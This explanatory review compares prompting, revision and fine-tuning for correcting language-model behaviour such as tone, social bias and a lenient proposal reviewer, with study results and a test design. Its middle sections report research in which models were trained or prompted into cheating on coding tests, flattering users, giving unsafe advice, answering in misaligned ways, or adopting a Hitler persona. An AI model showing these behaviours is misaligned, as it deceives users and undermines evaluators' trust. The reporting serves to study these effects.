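A company that builds voice assistants may want a model to answer the way people talk, with short words and simple sentences. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* compared a detailed prompt with fine-tuning for this purpose. The researchers scored each answer for Flesch reading ease, which is based on sentence length and syllables per word, and counted it as conversational if it scored at least 60.

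Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 10,000 question-and-answer pairs based on Wikipedia articles, and the researchers kept only answers that scored at least 75. They set aside 1,000 pairs for testing and trained on up to 9,000. The table shows the percentage of conversational answers. The figures for fine-tuned Llama are from one of the best training settings.

| Model | Prompt alone | 100 training examples | 1,000 | 9,000 |
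|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4 | 90.8 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6 | 90.1 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 97.9 |

Fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough to change the style of all three models, though it had almost no effect on Llama with the least suitable training settings.

The comparison was not an even one. The prompt asked for a natural, conversational tone, one to four sentences and a Flesch score above 60, but it didn't explain that short words and short sentences raise the score. The fine-tuned models had seen at least 100 answers that were selected using the very measure on which they were tested. The researchers didn't test any examples in a prompt, although a hundred answers of this length would easily fit in one. The study shows that fine-tuning can change a model's style with little data, but not that it works better than showing the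 model the same data. (Restack, the company that sponsored the study, sells software for running fine-tuned models.)

### When revision beat training

Raj and colleagues found that fine-tuning did little to reduce social stereotyping, but that having the models revise their first answers using the written rule worked much better. They ranked their methods and 11 earlier ones by their results on five tests of bias. For all three models, the top two methods were revision alone and fine-tuning followed by revision.

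The table shows results on one of these tests, WinoBias, in which a model must identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about people's occupations. Each figure is the gap, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy on sentences that fit gender stereotypes and its accuracy on sentences that go against them.

| Model | No correction | Rule | Rule and example | Fine-tuning | Revision | Fine-tuning and revision |
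|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 26.1 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 15.2 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

Neither prompt made a real difference, and the small changes after fine-tuning could be due to chance. Revision more than halved the gap in every model. Fine-tuning before revision seems to have helped only the smallest model.

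Fine-tuning may have failed here because the training task was so different from the tests. The models were trained to correct prejudiced statements, but were tested on interpreting pronouns, comparing sentences or answering multiple-choice questions. The training and test tasks had the same form in the studies of forecasting, tool schemas, job applicants and tone of voice, and largely the same form in Salimian and colleagues' study of refusals and Jhaveri and colleagues' number game. The small amount of data is a less likely cause, since 100 examples were enough to change a model's tone.

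Revision had other advantages over fine-tuning. It used more computing time, and the model's input included the rule and its own first answer, while the fine-tuned model was given neither the rule nor a draft. Revision by itself doesn't change the weights, so its success shows that some biases that survive an ordinary prompt can be reduced without training.

Revision didn't reduce bias in every test. When Llama 3.1 8B continued sentences about people from different groups, revision left the share of negative continuations almost unchanged, at 10.3%, whereas the rule alone roughly halved it. Revision also slightly increased Llama 3.3 70B's bias on questions whose text contained the answer.

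The developer of the lenient reviewer could therefore try having the model revise its reviews before collecting several hundred reviews for training. The model would write a review, then reread the proposal and its own verdict alongside the rule about planned comparisons. If it still approves plans with unfair comparisons, the developer could next try training it on reviews of real proposals rather than on general lessons about leniency.

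## What else changes when a correction is trained in?

When fine-tuning teaches a model the wrong feature of its examples, the mistake can appear in any conversation, whatever the prompt, until someone retrains or replaces the model.

### Rejecting true facts

Developers usually assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn whatever sets one collection apart from the rest. They studied Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released all the training data.

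One collection contained about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against mistaken users. About 250 asked questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the target answer pointed out that he didn't. After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The target answers were correct, but in the training data the form of the question predicted a denial just as well as the false claim did.

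To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of these denials and of ordinary answers about real inventions. Removing denials or adding ordinary answers made the models reject fewer true facts, and they still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. This supports pairing the lenient reviewer's rejections with approvals of similar proposals.

Those 250 examples were a tiny part of a training set of about 940,000, so a developer could easily overlook them. Later reinforcement learning strengthened some of Tülu 3's misplaced habits and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. Versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion weights all had such habits, so making the model larger didn't remove them either.

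Examples in the prompt did weaken the habit of rejecting real inventions, but probably not because the model learned from their content. Every kind of example that Murray and colleagues tried reduced the habit, including unrelated conversations and further denials of false inventions. Ten denials reduced it more than one correct answer about a real invention did. Murray and colleagues suspect that any added text makes the prompt less like the short, isolated questions in the training data. A developer who finds that a worked example helps should therefore also try an unrelated example of the same length.

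### Lower loss, worse behaviour

A bad training run can still have a low loss. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to follow three customer-service procedures. Each procedure was a branching flowchart, and the models learned it from sample conversations without seeing the flowchart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played the customer in 200 conversations with each model, and two judges scored from 1 to 5 how well the model had followed the procedure. The table compares LoRA at rank 32 with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

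| Procedure | Claude's score: LoRA | Full | GPT-4.1's score: LoRA | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 2.54 | 4.11 | 3.64 | 4.32 |
| Zoom support | 3.99 | 4.50 | 4.34 | 4.56 |
| Insurance claims | 1.90 | 4.47 | 3.15 | 4.17 |

Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on every procedure, although the gap was much smaller with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Yet on travel booking, LoRA had a lower average loss on conversations kept out of training (0.81 versus 0.89). The LoRA model brought 99% of its conversations to some kind of ending, but it often skipped steps or finished too early.

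Both results can be true because most of the tokens that count towards the loss are just wording. Suppose a reply has 50 tokens and only one of them decides which step comes next. A model with an average loss of 0.78 on the other 49 tokens, but which gives the right decision a probability of only 10%, has an overall loss of 0.81. A model that is worse at the wording, with a loss of 0.906 per token, but gives the right decision a probability of 90%, has an overall loss of 0.89. The second model follows the procedure far better. (Only the two overall losses come from the study.)

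The loss also measures how well a model continues a correct conversation. But in use, the model continues from its own earlier replies, so one skipped question can spoil the rest of the conversation.

Dennis and colleagues likewise conclude that LoRA learned the wording without learning the procedure, but they didn't measure the loss on decisions separately. A simpler explanation may be that they tested LoRA after its loss had risen. The loss was lowest after three passes through the data, but they trained the LoRA models for 20 and describe selecting the best version only for full fine-tuning. If they tested LoRA after all 20 passes, the model that behaved badly may no longer have had the lower loss.

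They also used only one learning rate for LoRA (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). They argue that another rate wouldn't have helped, because even the best possible approximation at rank 128 would capture only 43% to 51% of the changes made by full fine-tuning, measured by their squared size. But LoRA doesn't have to reproduce those changes if different ones would lead to the same behaviour. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) tested the same two learning rates on a classification task. At those rates, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best result, and full fine-tuning scored 0.2 points below its own.

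LoRA's lower loss in the procedure study is unusual. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, though LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The procedure study is therefore weak evidence against LoRA in general, but it does give a developer good reason to judge the lenient reviewer by its verdicts rather than its loss.

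### One training set, five models

The same training data can also affect models differently. Marín (2025), in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, asked models whether there was still time to act. In one scenario, a team has to respond to a chemical spill within 20 minutes, but the alert went out 25 minutes ago. Marín then used LoRA to train five models on 200 examples, in half of which the deadline had already passed.

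| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 37.5 | 50.0 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 75.0 | 50.0 |

Four models improved and Phi-3-mini got worse. Marín suggests the training settings were too aggressive for such a small model and erased some of what it had learned before. But the test had only eight scenarios, worth 12.5 points each. Phi-3-mini lost two scenarios, and Mistral and DeepSeek each gained one. The models' word choice was also partly random, so differences this small could be due to chance.

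The wording of the test mattered at least as much as the training. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi-3-mini all scored 100% with conversational prompts. They lost between 25 and 62.5 points when Marín switched to a more structured prompt and marked the answers more strictly. A developer who tests a trained model with only one prompt could mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the training.

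### How far a trained habit spreads

A correction trained under one prompt may not hold under another. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this with four habits: mentioning goblins, keeping reasoning short, agreeing with users, and cheating on coding tests. They trained two small models on each habit under each of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), producing 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how narrow each habit was, meaning how much more often it appeared under its training prompt than under other prompts.

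They propose that a model has a default persona, which is how it behaves without a system prompt, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that keeps the model close to its default should therefore spread widely, while training under an unusual prompt should stay more local. Before training, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default. Greater distance went with narrower habits, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. (The paper's abstract has this the wrong way round.)

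For example, Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on coding tests under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." It then cheated on 69.0% of tests under that prompt and 69.5% under others. Zhao and colleagues also intervened directly by first training a model to respond under an unusual prompt as it would by default. Habits they later trained under that prompt spread more widely in all nine comparisons, which is better evidence of cause than the correlations.

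In each of the 1,000 sycophancy training examples, a user proposed the correct solution to a simple arithmetic problem, and the model praised the user before checking the solution. After training, models confirmed wrong solutions 67% of the time under the training prompts and 46% under others. In Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, putting examples of agreeing with a correct user in the prompt mostly reduced sycophancy. Those examples showed the model reasoning through the question, whereas putting the praise first may have taught Zhao and colleagues' models to agree before working through the problem. This is only a guess, because the tasks and models also differed.

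Habits can spread to new topics as well as new prompts. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to be sycophantic or to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, and then tested them on others. The rates on the two topics roughly followed the equation

Φ⁻¹(*p*_other) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained).

Here *p*_trained is how often the habit appears on the training topic, and *p*_other is how often it appears on the other topic. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 31% becomes −0.5. If α is −1 and β is 0.5, a habit that appears 84% of the time on the training topic appears 31% of the time on the other. If α is 0 and β is 1, the two rates are equal. Sycophancy was close to the second case, so a model that learned to flatter users about legal questions did so about as often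 on finance or sport.

LoRA and weight decay (a common way to restrain training) limited the spread mainly by weakening the habit on the training topic too. Training only the last three layers limited the spread of unsafe advice, but not of sycophancy.

Both studies trained bad habits into models. If corrections spread in the same way, a model that learned strictness from machine-learning proposals might also judge biology proposals more strictly, which the developer would probably want, but it might judge students' essays more harshly too. Zhao and colleagues largely confined a habit to the training prompt by penalising changes to the model's default responses during training. The penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen3-4B, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly.

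### Prompts can have broad effects too

Narrow examples in a prompt can change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions, even without training. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, tested models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families. After seeing 16 examples of bad behaviour in one area, the models gave misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions between 1% and 24% of the time, depending on the model and the area. Two examples were sometimes enough to cause this, and larger models were usually more susceptible.

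Later tests found that many models resist this. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports in the prompt. When the advice was presented as documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions less than 1% of the time. The rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers. The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1, weaker still in Kimi K2.5, and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5.

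A prompt also presents a worked example as behaviour to continue, so even a good example might affect more of the model's behaviour than intended. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a forum report by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, describes giving Llama 3.3 70B harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life as questions and answers, without his name. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Another model rated its answers to five unrelated questions for alignment on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average score fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the average fell less, from 91 to 74.

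The identity change also occurred in GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B, though GPT-OSS 120B was least susceptible. Facts about US presidents and the Terminator had similar effects. But three datasets from earlier work on odd generalisation after fine-tuning, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, produced almost no change as prompt examples, with up to 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can only evoke a character the model has already learned well. They also accept that the effect is largely role-play, because the models often identify the prompt as a request for role-play.

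### Undoing a correction

A developer can undo a correction in a prompt by deleting it. Undoing fine-tuning requires returning to the earlier weights or, with LoRA, removing the added matrices if the developer has kept them separate. Both of these methods also remove anything else the training improved.

Adding counter-examples to the prompt is a less reliable way to undo training. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts, then gave it examples of ordinary AI assistant answers. When the model had made two passes through the training data, these examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment, but after five passes they recovered only 14%.

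With four to eight ordinary answers as counter-examples, models trained for one or two passes became more likely to identify as Hitler, and only further examples reversed this. Berczi and colleagues think that the question-and-answer format initially triggered the trained behaviour because it resembled the training data. If so, this is another way a correct example can strengthen a habit through its format.

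OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how hard it can be to remove a trained habit. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and its training unintentionally rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent's prompt as a stopgap to curb the mentions.

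### Costs and checks

| | Worked example | Written rule | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| To undo it | Delete the example | Delete the rule | Restore the old weights or retrain |
| Where it applies | Prompts that include it | Prompts that include it | Potentially every prompt |
| Main running cost | Rereading a long text | Rereading a short text | Little or none |
| Cost of a change | Write and test a new example | Write and test a new rule | Prepare data, retrain and test again |

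Whether fine-tuning saves money depends on how often the developer uses the model. Suppose data and training cost $2,000, and the examples in a prompt add one cent to each review. Fine-tuning then pays for itself after 200,000 reviews, if the developer never has to repeat it. A one-sentence rule adds much less than a cent, so replacing it with fine-tuning would take far more reviews to pay off.

The savings can be much larger if training lets a small model do the work of a large one. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, 2026) compared a fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model with a leading model that had the whole procedure in its prompt. The small model achieved 87% to 98% of the leading model's quality at about a hundredth of the cost, but each change to the procedure required a new deployment.

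All three methods need tests on both flawed and sound proposals, but fine-tuning needs wider ones because it can change behaviour the developer didn't think to test. The developer should compare the lenient reviewer with its earlier version on other tasks, topics and system prompts. Some tests should closely resemble the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined methods that seemed to stop bad behaviour from spreading after training. The behaviour was rare under generic prompts but returned when prompts contained cues from the training data, and those cues were hard to predict.

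## How can the three methods be compared fairly?

A fair comparison has to separate the effect of each method from the other changes that come with it. Besides teaching a lesson, a raw example makes the prompt longer and adds a layout and a verdict that the model can copy. If the developer presents it as an earlier exchange, it also turns a single question into a conversation. Any of these changes could affect a model's bias. Fine-tuning brings a different problem, because the model usually sees hundreds of examples instead of one.

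### The effect of adding anything at all

In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested eight models for nine human biases, such as underestimating how long a project will take. Each model faced the same decision in a neutral description and in a slanted one, and the bias score measured how much the slant changed the answer. The models did this with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after one in which the user showed a bias. The table gives average scores for four of the models, where 0 means no bias.

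| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Adding a neutral message raised Llama's score by 0.086, and making the message biased lowered it by 0.035. Without the neutral message for comparison, the net rise of 0.051 would have seemed to come from the user's bias. In GPT-4o the two effects cancelled out. The neutral message raised the score in seven of the eight models, but the score doesn't reflect the direction of a bias, so a message that only made the answers more erratic would raise it too. These were also users' messages, not worked examples, which could have a larger or smaller effect.

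Filler can itself affect the results, so a test also needs a baseline without it. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) told an agent partway through a search task to commit to a strategy. They ran 100 questions ten times each and measured how much the number of steps varied between runs, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This was 0.112 for the ordinary agent, 0.132 with neutral filler of the same length and 0.095 with the instruction. The instruction therefore reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler, but by only 15% compared with the ordinary agent, and the smaller reduction was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A developer deciding whether to use the instruction needs the comparison with the ordinary agent, because the comparison with filler shows only whether the instruction did more than add text.

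Irrelevant text in a prompt can produce as large an improvement as the text being tested. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), adding French–English vocabulary to a prompt raised a small model's score on English tests by 2.3 points, but adding unrelated statements raised it by 2.6.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) shows a good way to design filler. Huang gave nine model configurations AI-written data-science guides that included worked examples. The filler was a guide to office supplies with a similar layout and a length within 1% of the relevant guide's. The models completed 68.3% of tasks with no guide, 67.5% with the relevant guide and 66.9% with the office guide, and none of these differences was significant.

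Blank space is a poor choice of filler because it can lower scores more than neutral text of the same length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 59.1% on a general knowledge test with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) concludes from tests with blank space that length alone hurts performance, but the blank space itself may have caused part of the drop.

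Researchers can learn more about which part of an example matters by randomising only the answers than by using filler. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) gave models a Swiss politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 survey questions and had them predict the politician's answer to another. They counted a model as biased if it predicted "yes" more or less often than the politicians answered "yes".

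Haller and colleagues reworded each target question 50 times to see how much the bias score changed. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the standard deviation was 23.3 points with no examples, 16.5 with examples that had random answers and 16.2 with examples that had real ones. Most of the reduction therefore came from the examples' questions and yes-or-no format. Real answers helped steady the score much more in the 405-billion-weight version, where the standard deviations were 30.1, 19.9 and 11.5. Even when random and real answers steadied a score about equally, they could produce quite different scores, and in some cases bias in opposite directions. The last example in the prompt also strongly influenced the score.

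### Giving fine-tuning the same information

Earlier comparisons of fine-tuning and in-context learning reached conflicting results. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflict to unequal conditions. Some studies that favoured fine-tuning used different model sizes or different numbers of examples, while some that favoured prompting had fine-tuned the model for only one pass through the data.

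Ghosh and colleagues gave 18 models the same strings from invented languages, either in the prompt or as training data, and compared the two methods at their best settings. Fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language, but the methods did equally well on other languages. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, had also used the same models and numbers of examples for both methods, and found that the methods generalised similarly. Neither study tried to correct a model's bias.

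For the lenient reviewer, giving the methods equal information means fine-tuning on only the single example in the prompt. Fine-tuning can work with that little data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used one training example to repair the safety of fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning can also be tested against a placebo. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) trained a small coding model on information about its past errors, and trained another copy on the same information matched to the wrong problems. With four attempts at each problem, the untrained model and the correctly trained one each passed the visible tests on 8 problems, and the mismatched one passed on 10. These numbers are too small to show that the content was useless. For the lenient reviewer, a similar placebo would be training on the target reviews shuffled among the proposals.

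The test prompt can also favour one method. Khedar and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3 32B got 8 of 11 cases right with the prompt used in their application. With a more general prompt, the model got none right because it recommended actions that were not among the five allowed. Khedar and colleagues therefore report how often each model gave an unusable answer, so that readers don't mistake format errors for poor judgement.

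### A better score without less bias

Even a well-controlled comparison can mislead if the test rewards a shortcut. In *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026) took one question from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, and either put it in the prompt with its answer or trained the model on it using reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning. The table shows Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy, in per cent, when the same example was used each way.

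| | BBQ | CrowS-Pairs | GenMO | StereoSet | WinoQueer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 79.9 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 27.6 | 57.2 |
| Example in training | 87.8 | 60.4 | 76.5 | 36.3 | 69.9 |
| Example in the prompt | 99.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 78.3 | 91.4 |
| Developer's chat version | 96.1 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 56.7 | 83.7 |

(Deng and colleagues' headline figure for training is 92.9%, but it comes from a different example.)

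The models' reasoning suggests how one question could have such a large effect. They had learned to answer "Not enough information" whenever the text didn't point to anyone in particular. BBQ rewards this answer, but a model can learn to give it without becoming any fairer when it has to choose someone. The same shortcut might explain why all of Raj and colleagues' models got a perfect bias score on BBQ when given a rule and an example.

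Results on tests that don't reward abstention would be better evidence of fairness. The original versions of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet don't reward it, because they measure which sentences a model prefers. But Deng and colleagues report accuracy on both, which requires a right answer, and that may again be to abstain. The gains on the other four tests are therefore weak evidence of fairness. They were also uneven. With the example in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.9% on BBQ but 52.6% on CrowS-Pairs and 42.3% on StereoSet.

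Some of the improvement had nothing to do with bias. Without an example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.4% on BBQ and Mistral 7B scored zero, while random guessing among the three options would score about 33%. These were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, and they probably failed to answer in the required form.

BBQ scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Qwen3 30B's bias score on ambiguous questions about age ranged from 0.16 to 0.31 across 22 prompts.

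### A test for the lenient reviewer

The following test would compare the three methods on the lenient reviewer while controlling for most of these problems.

| Condition | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The ordinary prompt |
| Filler | A text on another subject with the example's length and layout |
| Raw example | A flawed proposal and the review rejecting it |
| Rule | A short rule drawn from that example |
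| Rule and example | Both of these |
| Fine-tuning on one | Training on that example alone |
| Fine-tuning on many | Training on several hundred reviews, half of them approvals |

The filler might be a recipe and a short comment on it, ending "Course: dessert". If the raw example appears as an earlier exchange, the filler should too.

Whoever writes the rule should see only the example. The developer refined the rule about planned comparisons by thinking of a sound experiment on longer training, which isn't in the example. A rule written that way contains more information than the example it is compared with.

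A single example would show only how that example works, so the test should use about 20 that differ in topic, flaw, length and tone. Each example needs its own rule and its own fine-tuned model. Fettach and De Bie similarly drew their examples three times and never tested a model on an article that was among its examples. Fine-tuning on many reviews also needs several runs with different training sets.

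The test proposals should cover topics that appear in neither the examples nor the training data. If the examples and training data are all about language models, the test could use proposals on robotics and protein design. The reviewer should have to approve or reject each proposal, because otherwise it could ask for more information every time, much as Deng and colleagues' models did. The main results are the approval rates for flawed and sound proposals, with unusable answers counted separately. The researchers could also record the probability of "approve", as Gumaan did for repeated tool calls, to detect changes too small to alter a verdict.

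If the prompt has room for all of the training reviews, an eighth condition that includes them there would be worth adding. Most existing studies of fine-tuning lack this condition.

### How many proposals?

Suppose the reviewer approves 50% of flawed proposals in one condition and 40% in another. The number of proposals needed in each condition is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

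*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The test should be two-sided because an example may make the reviewer worse. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so each condition needs about 390 flawed proposals. Detecting a fall of 5 points instead of 10 would take about four times as many.

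This assumes that each condition gets different proposals. If every condition gets the same ones, the researchers can compare two verdicts on each proposal, and differences in how tempting the proposals are to approve largely cancel out. What matters then is *D*, the share of proposals whose verdict differs between the two conditions. For a 10-point difference, the formula becomes

*n* = [1.96√*D* + 0.84√(*D* − 0.1²)]² / 0.1².

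If the two verdicts on a proposal were unrelated, *D* would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the test would still need about 390 proposals. But the reviewer will often wrongly approve the same proposal in both conditions. Suppose 15% of the verdicts change from approve to reject and 5% change the other way. *D* is then 0.2, and about 155 proposals are enough. A small pilot could estimate *D*.

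Several things push the number back up:

- **Repeated runs.** Running the same proposal again does not add an independent item. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each task 13 times, but by its own calculation those runs were worth only about one to five independent ones, depending on the model and the outcome.
- **Shared examples.** Suppose 400 verdicts come from 20 examples, each used with 20 proposals, and verdicts that share an example have a correlation of 0.05. The 400 verdicts are then worth 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 205 independent ones.
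- **Sound proposals.** Detecting a 10-point change in the gap between the two approval rates takes about 530 flawed and 530 sound proposals per condition without pairing, if the reviewer approves about 90% of the sound ones throughout.
- **Several comparisons.** Dividing the 5% significance level among three planned comparisons raises 390 to a little over 500.

### Telling the explanations apart

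If the raw example raises the approval rate for flawed proposals, the other results can help show why.

| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Any added text or turn | Filler does about as much harm as the example |
| Surface form typical of lenient reviews | The example does more harm than filler, and cutting its compliments reduces the harm |
| A wrong lesson about topic or length | The harm is concentrated in proposals that differ from the example in that feature |
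| Trouble recognising flaws | The example and the rule both fail to widen the gap between approval rates, but training on many reviews widens it |

Copying the verdict would do a different kind of harm, because a reviewer that copied "reject" would turn down more proposals, both sound and flawed. To check for this, the researchers could also test a corrected version of each example that earns an approval, such as the filtering proposal with equal training. A reviewer that copies verdicts would then approve more proposals of both kinds.

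If fine-tuning on one example works much better than putting that example in the prompt, changing the weights probably matters in itself. If fine-tuning works only with many reviews, and putting the same reviews in a prompt works just as well, fine-tuning's advantage probably comes from the extra information.

Finding no significant difference would not show that two methods are equally good. With 390 separate proposals in each condition, the test would miss a real difference of 5 points about 70% of the time.
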